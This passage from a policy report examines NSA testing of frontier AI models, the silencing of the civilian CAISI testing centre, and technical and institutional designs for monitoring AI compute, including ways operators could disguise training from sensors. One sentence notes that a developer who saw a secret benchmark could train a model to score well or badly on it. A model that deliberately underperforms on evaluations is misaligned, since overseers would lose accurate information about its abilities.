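The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Officials kept the framework private anyway. Three people familiar with the discussions said only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).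 The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework limits the NSA's use of submitted models.

### What happened to CAISI

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. The story, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They also said White House officials had ordered the removal of the May announcement. CAISI continued to test models internally. Some officials resented the order because they thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already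 doing.

A public document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, supports part of this account. Trump issued the memorandum, which covers the use of AI for national security, on 5 June. According to the Journal, its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI.

On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the President's science adviser. He praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the agency and keep publishing where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He cited CAISI's public research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. American businesses could use that research in deciding whether to adopt the models, but a classified report would not have reached most of them.

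By November the centre had clearly stopped publishing, whoever gave the instruction. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that it had released no recent research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had begun calling AI "super intelligence" in September.

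Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect people who still worked at the centre, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry, while others thought that being closer to the President might bring the centre more money and attention. If the account is right, the centre moved closer to the President's staff rather than under the NSA. But because the arrangement is informal, there is no order for Congress to read or a court to review.

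The President's staff were relying more on intelligence officials. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the NSA. None of the force's four leaders works for the Commerce Department. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the other three as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

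Civilian and intelligence staff still worked together on some of the government's public advice, which the NSA had not entirely taken over. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA produced joint incident guidance. But in early December, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office issued a joint statement on AI and encryption without NIST, which publishes the government's encryption standards.

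Of the three routes to military or intelligence control, this was mostly a transfer. The NSA's new task appeared in the Federal Register, but the instructions that silenced the civilian tester were sent privately, and the public learned of them from leaks.

### An examiner that is also a customer

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models". That goes well beyond the order, which offers the government early access only to models above the hacking threshold. The testing programme also excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* says that "access" could mean testing a model, using it through the company's own service or running a copy on government computers. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had yet supplied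 an unreleased model.

The June memorandum helps explain why the NSA would want more than a test. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military command for computer network operations. In the spring he set up a joint task force to put commercial models on top-secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. A former deputy commander said such tools were becoming essential for attack as well as defence.

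Current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA was already using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model found weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The agency now helps to decide which models need government scrutiny while having its own uses for the most dangerous ones, though nothing suggests that it obtained Mythos through the testing programme.

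Developers have some power to set conditions on the NSA's use of their models. In May unnamed officials described a planned contract between the NSA and Anthropic that would exclude use of the model on Americans' data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House wanted the contract to serve as a template for other companies. Anthropic could bargain because the NSA wanted its product, whereas a cloud customer listed in a compute register has nothing comparable to withhold.

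The part of the memorandum that concerns compute directs the NSA's AI Security Center, together with defence, energy and intelligence officials, to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could include sharing information and joint testing. Data centres have good reason to be protected from foreign spies. No public evidence shows that the work gives the NSA customer records, but it brings NSA staff into regular contact with the companies that hold them.

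### Reports of delayed models

In early December, several reporters described a much less voluntary system. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down. The administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared this to a secret regulatory regime and mostly approved of it.

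The sources were mostly unnamed, and the story does not specify the models, the legal power officials used or what happened when a company objected. The government may simply have asked for a delay. A company that wants federal contracts and depends on export decisions might agree to one that nobody could legally impose, and a voluntary review would then work much like a licence. Without seeing the framework or a statement from a developer, outsiders cannot tell how close the system is to licensing.

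The evidence about encryption is better. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told both the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break codes. The administration then asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had stopped. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that all three had stopped.

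On 2 December, the NSA publicly urged operators of sensitive networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that the warning followed private disclosures by AI companies. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that they saw no immediate threat.

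The reported next steps would give the NSA more control. Reuters' two sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for researchers who do sensitive code-breaking work with AI, limits on what commercial users could do, and a first look for itself at significant findings. The NSA may drop these proposals. A first look would let the agency warn the owners of vulnerable systems before criminals or foreign governments learned of a flaw. It would also let the agency use the flaw to read other people's messages in the meantime.

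### Is the NSA the right tester?

The NSA knows how foreign services break into networks, but it cannot share much of that knowledge with testers who lack clearances. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities and handle a sudden failure of encryption. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters site. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies to lack early access to models that can hack, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

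The argument that the NSA should test AI models because it has more skill than CAISI is partly circular. CAISI is weak in large part because the government gives it only $10 million a year. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities. The argument also applies only to hacking, while CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers too. The order sets up no benchmark for those dangers, and the NSA has no obvious advantage in testing for them.

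There are two reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy and criticizes the order, accepts that publishing the benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can and cannot detect. A developer that had seen the questions could also train a model to do well or badly on them. Neither reason applies to a compute threshold, which must be public for developers to obey it.

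In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects to how much else is secret under the order. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office. By contrast, regulators of medicines and cars publish at least some of their criteria and keep records that courts or independent experts can eventually examine. Hickok also doubts that many foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

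The hardest objection to answer is that the NSA's two missions conflict. The same conflict counted against its role under the 1984 directive. If a test shows that a model can break into a common type of server, the NSA may prefer to keep the flaw secret for a while. The order partly addresses this by creating a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, but it does not require the NSA to share everything it learns from testing with the clearinghouse.

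No public evidence shows that the NSA has misused a model that a developer submitted for testing. That is only mildly reassuring, because the programme is a few months old and almost nobody outside it could find out about any misuse.

### Proposed repairs

The most detailed proposal is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Its main criticism is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

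This would probably catch technical errors. It would do less to address the NSA's conflict of interest, because the assessors work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor from a national laboratory under the Energy Department, or from a properly funded CAISI, would be further from the NSA's own operations. Adding reviewers also takes time, and the government has at most 30 days with each model.

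The federation's second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners" after consulting the NSA and CISA. Early access to a powerful model helps a bank or power company find its own weaknesses before attackers do, so the choice of partners matters a lot to them. Published criteria would let excluded companies see why they were left out, and would give NIST, a civilian agency, a definite job. The NSA could still keep its test questions secret.

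Budd asked that CAISI work with the NSA and publish what it safely can, which would need no new law. Some legislators have drafted bills to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, but none had passed by May. Such a law would make it harder to silence CAISI with a private instruction, especially if the law required regular public reports.

None of these proposals would limit what the NSA may do with a submitted model after the test. The order already provides for requirements on use, and the White House could publish that part of the framework without revealing any test questions.

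## Technical designs that limit what monitoring reveals

Rules on how the NSA may use a submitted model or a customer register work only if the agency obeys them, and outsiders can rarely check whether it does. Engineers have been working on technical designs that give the monitoring agency an answer without revealing the data behind it. Some of these designs run on real chips, but only with small models or a handful of chips. Nobody seems to have combined them into a working check on the largest training runs.

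| Design | What it discloses, and to whom | Possible use to a security agency | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | The chip's identity and software, to whoever may query it | An inventory of chips, including those with outdated software | In commercial use |
| Sealed compute log | Operations per chip, to a regulator or a sealed processor on site | Size and timing of training runs | On paper |
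| Power sensor | When a chip trains, serves users or sits idle, to the sensor's owner | A laboratory's working schedule | Tested on one chip |
| Network tap | Fingerprints of the traffic, to the verifier | Volume and timing of traffic | On paper |
| Re-running samples | Model and training data, to the auditor | Methods and models worth stealing | Tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters |
| Secure enclave | An agreed result, to the parties | Little, if the result is only a score | Tested on one chip with a commercial model |
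| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether a statement is true, to anyone with the proof | Very little | Main parts tested on models of up to 13 billion parameters |

### Signed reports and sealed logs

In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about its own state. As in a delay-based location check, the verifier sends a random number and the chip signs its reply with a built-in key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate so that anyone can recognise the signature. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the reply also contains a hash of each layer of software the chip is running, which the verifier compares with the hashes it expected. Changing a single line of a layer would change its hash.

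Attestation is fast. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for a full attestation of a processor and a GPU, roughly 1% longer than the hardware's built-in procedure. But attestation shows only what software is loaded, so a regulator that wants to know how much computing a chip has done also needs a meter.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a meter that would count clock cycles or another sign of a chip's activity. A secure part of the chip would sign the totals. The meter is still a proposal. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that outsiders often cannot see in detail how a GPU is being used, even when it has its manufacturer's secure channel to the host computer.

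Totals for single chips are also not enough. An operator could claim that 80% of a data centre was answering users' queries when the whole building was training one model. It could also train a model in stages and bring in the earlier results as if they were ordinary data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore proposes that the log record a hash of any data that enters the cluster from outside. The log would take up about 30 megabytes for a million sources of data.

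In one family of designs, a second processor sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and wipes its secrets if anyone breaks in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that these processors could add up the records and release only the conclusion. This would give much more privacy than releasing the raw log, which a regulator, or any agency that obtained a copy, could use to reconstruct when each run started and how large it was.

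### Sensors outside the chip

With sensors, a monitor does not need to trust the chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested power readings on simulated data. Kimpson (2026) then tried a similar idea on real hardware in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamping a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recording 23.4 hours of current.

Two other studies in 2026 had trained detectors on examples of both training and permitted work. The detectors were 97% to 98% accurate in ordinary conditions, but one caught only 43% of training that was disguised in a way missing from its examples. Kimpson's detector was trained only on permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. Run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds,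 and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

One false alarm is too few to establish a rate. But if every chip in a cluster of 50,000 produced false alarms that often, inspectors would get about 5,700 an hour, so a real system would have to pool the readings. The test model also had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. An operator who can contaminate the recordings of permitted work may be able to make the detector fail without warning.

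The probe cannot read code or data, but over months its readings would show when a laboratory starts and stops training and how busy its service is. Daley worries about this kind of inference, and the verifier would own the readings.

Cameras are the least advanced option and the easiest to introduce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras, mainly to make sure no chips leave. The cameras would also film deliveries and the people who work there.

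How much network taps reveal depends on where they are. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), taps between servers could record random samples of all the data that enters and leaves the chips, while taps farther out capture less and may be less useful for verification. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps at the edge of the data centre and sending the verifier only hashes. The operator keeps the traffic itself. If the verifier later questions a hash, the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the verifier.

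In this design, a passive optical splitter on the cable to the verifier gives the operator a copy of everything sent along it, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Iraq had no such assurance about UNSCOM's relay stations. The splitter covers only that cable, so someone would still have to search the building for hidden transmitters. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

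A regulator could also restrict the network instead of watching it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text for users but not the constant exchange of data that a large training run needs. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. The main weakness is that progress in distributed training lets developers train over slower connections.

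### Re-running samples of the work

Shavit's proposal for checking training runs required an inspector to repeat parts of a run and get the same result. This is hard in practice because GPUs round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A dishonest operator could blame rounding for a discrepancy.

*OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, describes a model whose training anyone can reproduce exactly, step by step, even on different hardware. Gensyn achieved this partly by publishing all the training data and every intermediate version of the model, which few commercial developers would do.

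Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced the work of finished models exactly without slowing them down. The verifier needs to know the type of chip, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips, how many requests the chips processed together, and the exact model. It can then check a random sample. If an operator misreports 0.1% of its records, the chance that 3,200 samples include at least one false record is:

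1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,200 ≈ 96%

This holds regardless of the total number of records, so checking a huge service need not take much more work than checking a small one. But Cankaya did not test training, which involves additional kinds of calculation.

In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested a similar audit on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The company doing the work seals its records before it learns which steps the auditor will check. In a trial on a model with 7 billion parameters, the auditor chose ten of 100 steps at random, accepted the first seven and found a false entry in the eighth. Separate tests reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

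The auditing method made training a 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower, almost entirely because the chips had to calculate in a reproducible way. It also gives the auditor the model, its intermediate versions and samples of the training data, so an intelligence agency acting as auditor would get nearly everything worth stealing. Even a successful audit does not establish how much compute the company used.

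*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a design that reveals less. A program on the trainer's own machines records a fingerprint of the model at each update, repeats about 1% of the updates and produces a certificate that outsiders can check. The program added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use for a model with 2 billion parameters, and it caught almost all attempts to tamper with enough data to matter. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot break into the checking program. That assumption may be reasonable for academic papers, which Liu and Sharma had in mind, but a government trying to evade a treaty would have far more resources.

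Rival governments would need somewhere to repeat the work without exposing it. Scher and Thiergart suggest a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, and call this "a tall order".

### Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. Two parties can each put a secret into the enclave, use attestation to confirm which program will run, and receive only the result. For example, the program could compare two people's bank balances and report who is richer without revealing either balance.

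Trask and colleagues used an enclave on one Nvidia H100 to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions about dangerous subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. The industry group MLCommons supplied the questions, and the AI-auditing institute AVERI ran the test. Google did not see the questions, and AVERI did not get the model. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia in 2023, not from this test. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

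The same arrangement could let the NSA test a model for hacking ability without receiving a copy of the model or showing the developer the classified questions. The design provides for the enclave to release overall scores, but in the pilot AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves. In a hacking test the answers could be working attacks, so an NSA that received them would learn new ways to break into other people's computers. If the enclave released only a score, the NSA would learn little beyond how dangerous the model was.

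The pilot had other gaps. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code. Google also provided the cloud service and the system that signed and checked the attestation. An enclave's privacy depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not working together against the user. A government with legal power over both companies might be able to make them cooperate, which is a particular concern for foreign customers of American clouds and chips.

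A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The prover commits to its secret data in a way that prevents later changes. It then turns the calculation into a set of equations and proves that the committed data satisfy them, without revealing the data. A false statement has a negligible chance of passing.

The difficulty is how long the proofs take to compute. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. *zkLLMPoT* instead proves how well the finished model scores on texts that the auditor picks after the developer has committed to the model. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof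 took less than half a second.

The score does not show how much compute went into the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists proofs of the computation behind a model as a longer-term goal. Some researchers are more optimistic. Liu and Sharma cite a June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

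### One limit checked in two ways

Suppose a law forbids training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without a licence. A regulator checks a 90-day period at a cloud company with 50,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% utilisation. No customer has a licence.

With full workload logs, the regulator sees two training runs. Developer A used 10,000 chips for the whole period, or 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Developer B used 30,000 chips for 60 days:

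30,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

A and B are both below the limit, and their total of 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP would be too, even if they were secretly training one model together. But the remaining chip time amounts to another 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take a combined run well over the limit. The company says it used that time to answer users' queries. The regulator needs evidence of what the chips were doing to confirm this, so even a simple numerical limit can lead it to ask about the content of the work.

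With a yes-or-no proof, sealed processors would keep the same records on site. They would use the hashes to work out which jobs belonged to the same run, add up each run's operations and compare the total with the limit. The regulator would receive a signed statement that all 50,000 chips were accounted for and that no unlicensed run had exceeded 10^26 FLOP. An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof could in principle produce this statement, but nobody has demonstrated it on a cluster of this size.

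| Information | Full workload logs | Yes-or-no proof |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and location | 50,000 chips at a known address | The same, because inspectors must confirm that no chips are missing |
| Customers | A, B and everyone else who rented chips | None in the answer, though the cloud company still has their names |
| Size and dates of runs | 3.1 and 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with start and end dates | No unlicensed run above 10^26 FLOP in the 90 days |
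| Software | Versions and settings for each job | The checking program and the chips' basic software |
| Content of the work | Evidence that separates training from answering queries, possibly including code or data | None |
| Value to a security agency | Companies to spy on, their pace of work and perhaps their methods | The amount of compute at the site and where it is |

The proof protects A and B much better, provided the regulator cannot keep changing the limit it asks about. If it could, and the largest run was known to be between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, six answers would be enough to estimate its size to within about 7%. The law would have to fix the question and how often the regulator may ask it. It would also have to specify which records the regulator may open if the answer shows a violation, much as managed access does for chemical inspections.

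### Updates, keys and stored records

The programs that count operations and answer the regulator's queries can be changed by a software update. An update could add the customer's name to a report that previously contained only a total, without new equipment or a new law. A series of small updates could produce function creep as Koops defines it. Attestation helps detect updates because they change the software's hash. To understand a change, outsiders also need the source code and a way to confirm that it produces exactly the program on the chip. Trask and colleagues could not fully provide this in their pilot, and the lowest layers of a chip's software are secret.

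O'Gara and colleagues propose that chips reject any update to the monitoring system unless several countries have approved it. This is probably the strongest technical protection against a single government expanding the system, though it could delay urgent security fixes. They also want chip owners to know about and consent to every disclosure.

Whoever holds the keys that approve new software can decide what the monitoring system is used for. If the Commerce Department held them and a President gave them to the NSA, the NSA could reprogram the existing sensors and enclaves without replacing them. Dividing a key among several holders helps only if the holders are independent of each other. The Clipper chip's keys were to be split between two agencies, but both were part of the same government.

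O'Gara and colleagues also suggest enforcing the rules on the chip itself, so that it has less to report. For example, a chip might stop working when its licence expires. But this would give the licence issuer the power to shut down a data centre, which is what foreign buyers fear about kill switches.

None of these designs hides who owns the chips or where the building is, and a regulator that issues licences must know who holds them. Delay-based location checks reveal only a rough area, but inspectors who examine seals or install sensors need the exact address. Customer names can stay out of the regulator's files if the result of a check does not depend on them, but they remain in the cloud company's billing records, which an intelligence agency may be able to get without involving the regulator.

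Some designs create new records. In the network-tap proposal, the operator must keep all the traffic it might have to hand over, including what users typed, for as long as the agreement requires. Audits that repeat training steps need stored copies of the model from different stages of training. The verifier sees very little of this, but the data centre keeps a large archive that it might otherwise have deleted, and a thief or a government with a legal order could try to obtain it. Keeping the records with each operator avoids the central store that Sastry and colleagues expected to attract thieves, but every operator must then defend its own archive against foreign intelligence services.

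## Institutional rules that could keep compute monitoring civilian

Hardware can limit what a monitor sees, but people still decide who runs the monitoring, who pays for it and who may request its records. A legislature setting up a monitoring authority would have to make about ten such decisions. Most have precedents in earlier systems, which usually also show how the chosen rule can fail.

### Ten rules and their weak points

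| Rule | Failure it addresses | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted uses in the statute | Officials finding new uses for old records, as antitrust lawyers did with the Federal Reports Act | A vague entry such as "national security", or an amendment like the one that opened bank reports to intelligence analysts in 2001 |
| A ban on passing records on, or a warrant for each request | Another agency getting its own copy, as the Treasury did with census names in 1943 | An emergency law like section 1402, or requests too large for anyone to read, as at the IRS |
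| Its own technical staff and budget | Dependence on a security agency's skills, as at UNSCOM | A budget too small for the job, like CAISI's $10 million a year |
| Limits on officers on loan | Staff who report to their own governments, as American team leaders in Iraq did in 1991 | A shortage of engineers, or contractors whom the limit does not cover |
| Intelligence that flows in but not out, as at UNMOVIC | Inspectors collecting for a spy agency | Tips the monitor cannot check, or borrowed equipment that sends its owner a copy |
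| Software keys split between several bodies | One official reprogramming the sensors | Key holders who belong to the same government, as in the plan for the Clipper chip |
| A log of every search and an overseer who can stop one, as with SWIFT data | Analysts changing what they look for, as in SHAMROCK | A copy outside the logged system, or a president who can fire the overseer |
| Regular public reports | Surveillance growing in secret, as the Army's files did in the 1960s | Classification, or a private instruction to stop publishing, which CAISI reportedly received |
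| Criminal penalties, as in Title 13 | Officials breaking the rules at no cost | A law that permits the disclosure, as in 1943, or prosecutors who will not charge colleagues |
| An expiry date, as for Section 702 | Powers outlasting the emergency that justified them | Renewal inside a much larger bill, or court orders that outlive the law |

A list of permitted uses needs specific wording. A court could enforce a use such as "checking whether a training run needed a licence", but "protecting national security" would cover nearly anything a security agency wanted to do. The list should also apply to tables and summaries, since the most useful census data in 1942 contained no names. It should bind the agencies that receive records as well as the one that sends them.

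A total ban on sharing probably would not last, because a monitor that found a secret training run at a company owned by a foreign army would have to tell somebody with the power to act. Requiring a warrant for each named customer would be more durable. Warrants are usually impractical for bulk records, but very large training runs are rare. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds under Biden's order, and a judge could read 15 applications carefully. A warrant rule would suit a register with a high threshold much better than it would suit the November rule on remote access, which covers far smaller customers, with as few as 760 chips between them.

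The inward-only rule still lets a little information out. If the NSA tips off a monitor about a building and inspectors visit it the following week, the NSA learns that the monitor took the tip seriously, and may be able to guess what the inspectors found from what the monitor does next. The monitor could hide some of this by also visiting randomly chosen sites in the same period.

A government in a crisis could suspend nearly every rule in the table, so the form of the suspension matters a lot. Section 1402 lapsed after the war and the old census rule applied again, whereas the 2001 amendment on bank reports had no expiry and covered reports that banks had already filed. A compute law could require in advance that any suspension be public, end after a fixed time and apply only to new records. A later legislature could repeal that requirement too, but it would have to do so openly.

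These rules would also cost money, because an authority with its own engineers and inspectors would duplicate skills that security agencies already have. Legislators would have to fund that duplication every year. The clearest recent attempt to move a monitoring task out of military control has repeatedly faced the same problem.

### Satellite tracking moves to the Commerce Department

The US military tracks satellites and debris, catalogues their orbits and warns operators when two objects may collide. In 2018 President Trump's Space Policy Directive 3 told the Commerce Department to take over the basic warnings. The department's small Office of Space Commerce is building the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) to do this. The office's presentation *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026) attributes the change to the rapid rise in the number of objects in orbit and the Defense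 Department's need to concentrate on its own access to space and freedom to act there.

Operators give TraCSS the predicted positions of their satellites. The system compares these with the positions of other objects and sends a warning if two will pass dangerously close. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions*, the military's service runs in parallel for now so that operators can get used to the new one, and the military should eventually stop sending routine warnings. But it will go on monitoring objects in orbit and producing the authoritative catalogue. Commerce is therefore taking over the warning service but will still depend on the military's sensors and catalogue.

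The Space Force can also supply data to others. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026) cites reports that the Space Force agreed to trade catalogue data for observations from Stargaze, SpaceX's tracking system. Stargaze uses star trackers, the small cameras that Starlink satellites use to determine which way they are pointing, and processes more than 30 million sightings a day. A Space Force spokesperson said such exchanges with companies include some of the data Commerce receives for TraCSS. The agreement is not public, and it is unclear whether Commerce had any say in it.

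SpaceX offers warnings from its Stargaze tracking system free to operators who take part, so some people wondered whether the government still needed its own system. *SpaceX unveils Stargaze space tracking system* (Breaking Defense, 2026) quotes experts who pointed out that Stargaze covers only the lower part of low Earth orbit. Richard DalBello, who used to run the Commerce office, welcomed Stargaze but thought a civil system was still necessary.

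Commerce also buys private tracking data, sometimes jointly with the military. In September 2025 it and the Space Force licensed the catalogue of LeoLabs, a company that tracks objects in orbit. LeoLabs (2025) announced that the data would support both safety and security missions. The military has good reason to want such data, because GAO's *Space Situational Awareness* (2023) found geographical gaps in its sensor network. In August 2026 GAO recommended that the Space Force tell more users how to get commercial space data that other agencies had already bought. Sharing data this way is sensible, but it also makes it easier for the military to use data that a civilian agency bought. The military could likewise use satellite images or shipping records that a compute authority bought under a shared licence.

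Money has been a bigger obstacle to the transfer than military resistance. The Office of Space Commerce had $65 million in fiscal 2025. For 2026 the White House requested $10 million and sought to cancel TraCSS, although Trump's own directive had started it. Satellite and defence companies objected. Breaking Defense's *Appropriators restore funding for Commerce's TraCSS spacewatch effort* (2025) reported that budget committees in both chambers wanted to restore the money, and Congress eventually did. The final amount was $55 million according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026), or $52.5 million according to FedScoop.

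The funding dispute resumed within months, when the administration requested $11 million for 2027. According to isstracker.pl's *Commerce Department budget proposal would halt work on TraCSS*, the department planned to stop work while it developed a "new operating and financial structure", possibly with user fees. isstracker.pl's *House bill restores funding for TraCSS* reports that a House bill would again reverse the cut.

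The office's director, Taylor Jordan, told a House subcommittee in July that work on TraCSS was continuing. Jordan was weighing a government system, a contractor-owned one, or data bought as a service, according to FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty*. Fees became possible after a December 2025 order removed the words "free of direct user fees" from the 2018 directive, as isstracker.pl's *Office of Space Commerce weighing options for TraCSS user fees* explains. Fees would make the office less dependent on annual budgets, but operators might prefer SpaceX's free service, or the military's while it lasts.

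TraCSS has nevertheless grown quickly. It had 17 pilot users in February 2026. By November it had 90, with more than 15,580 satellites between them, according to the Office of Space Commerce's web page *Traffic Coordination System for Space*. But it was still a pilot in August, according to *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (Jewett, 2026). The office has put off publishing a new schedule until it has dealt with known technical risks.

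TraCSS is only a partly encouraging precedent for compute monitoring. The military was willing to hand over the job of sending warnings to thousands of commercial satellites because it distracted from watching adversaries. A register of AI customers would be an intelligence asset, and an agency that had one would not be eager to give it up. Even the willing handover is unfinished after eight years, so a legislature that wants civilians to run a compute register should probably put them in charge from the beginning.

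Thirteen governments have TraCSS accounts that let them read, but not change, data on spacecraft affiliated with their own country. An international compute register could usefully limit each member to its own country's records in the same way.

### The military's own computers

The public satellite catalogue has long left out the orbits of secret American military satellites, though amateur astronomers have published many of them. Compute monitoring would face the same exception for military secrets on a larger scale, and military data centres are harder for amateurs to study than satellites.

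The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems put on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company. National security is the responsibility of the member states, and they would hardly have accepted the law without this exemption. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers the civilian use of a system that a company sells to both a defence ministry and hospitals. But an army that trained a model only for itself would not have to report the training run to the AI Office, however large it was.

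Nuclear safeguards include a more careful version of this exception. The standard safeguards agreement for countries without nuclear weapons (INFCIRC/153) lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for non-weapon military use, which in practice means fuel for submarines and other naval vessels. Under paragraph 14, the state must show that it has not promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and must commit not to make weapons with it. The state and the International Atomic Energy Agency agree, as far as possible, on how long the exemption will last, and the state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. Inspection resumes when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive secret information about it.

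No state had used paragraph 14 when Australia and Brazil began discussing submarine fuel with the agency. Critics consider the paragraph a serious loophole, because some naval fuel is also suitable for bombs and inspectors might not see it for decades. The agency would at least know how much fuel was left out of its accounts. An exemption for military compute could also require states to declare the total, but the EU's exclusion does not.

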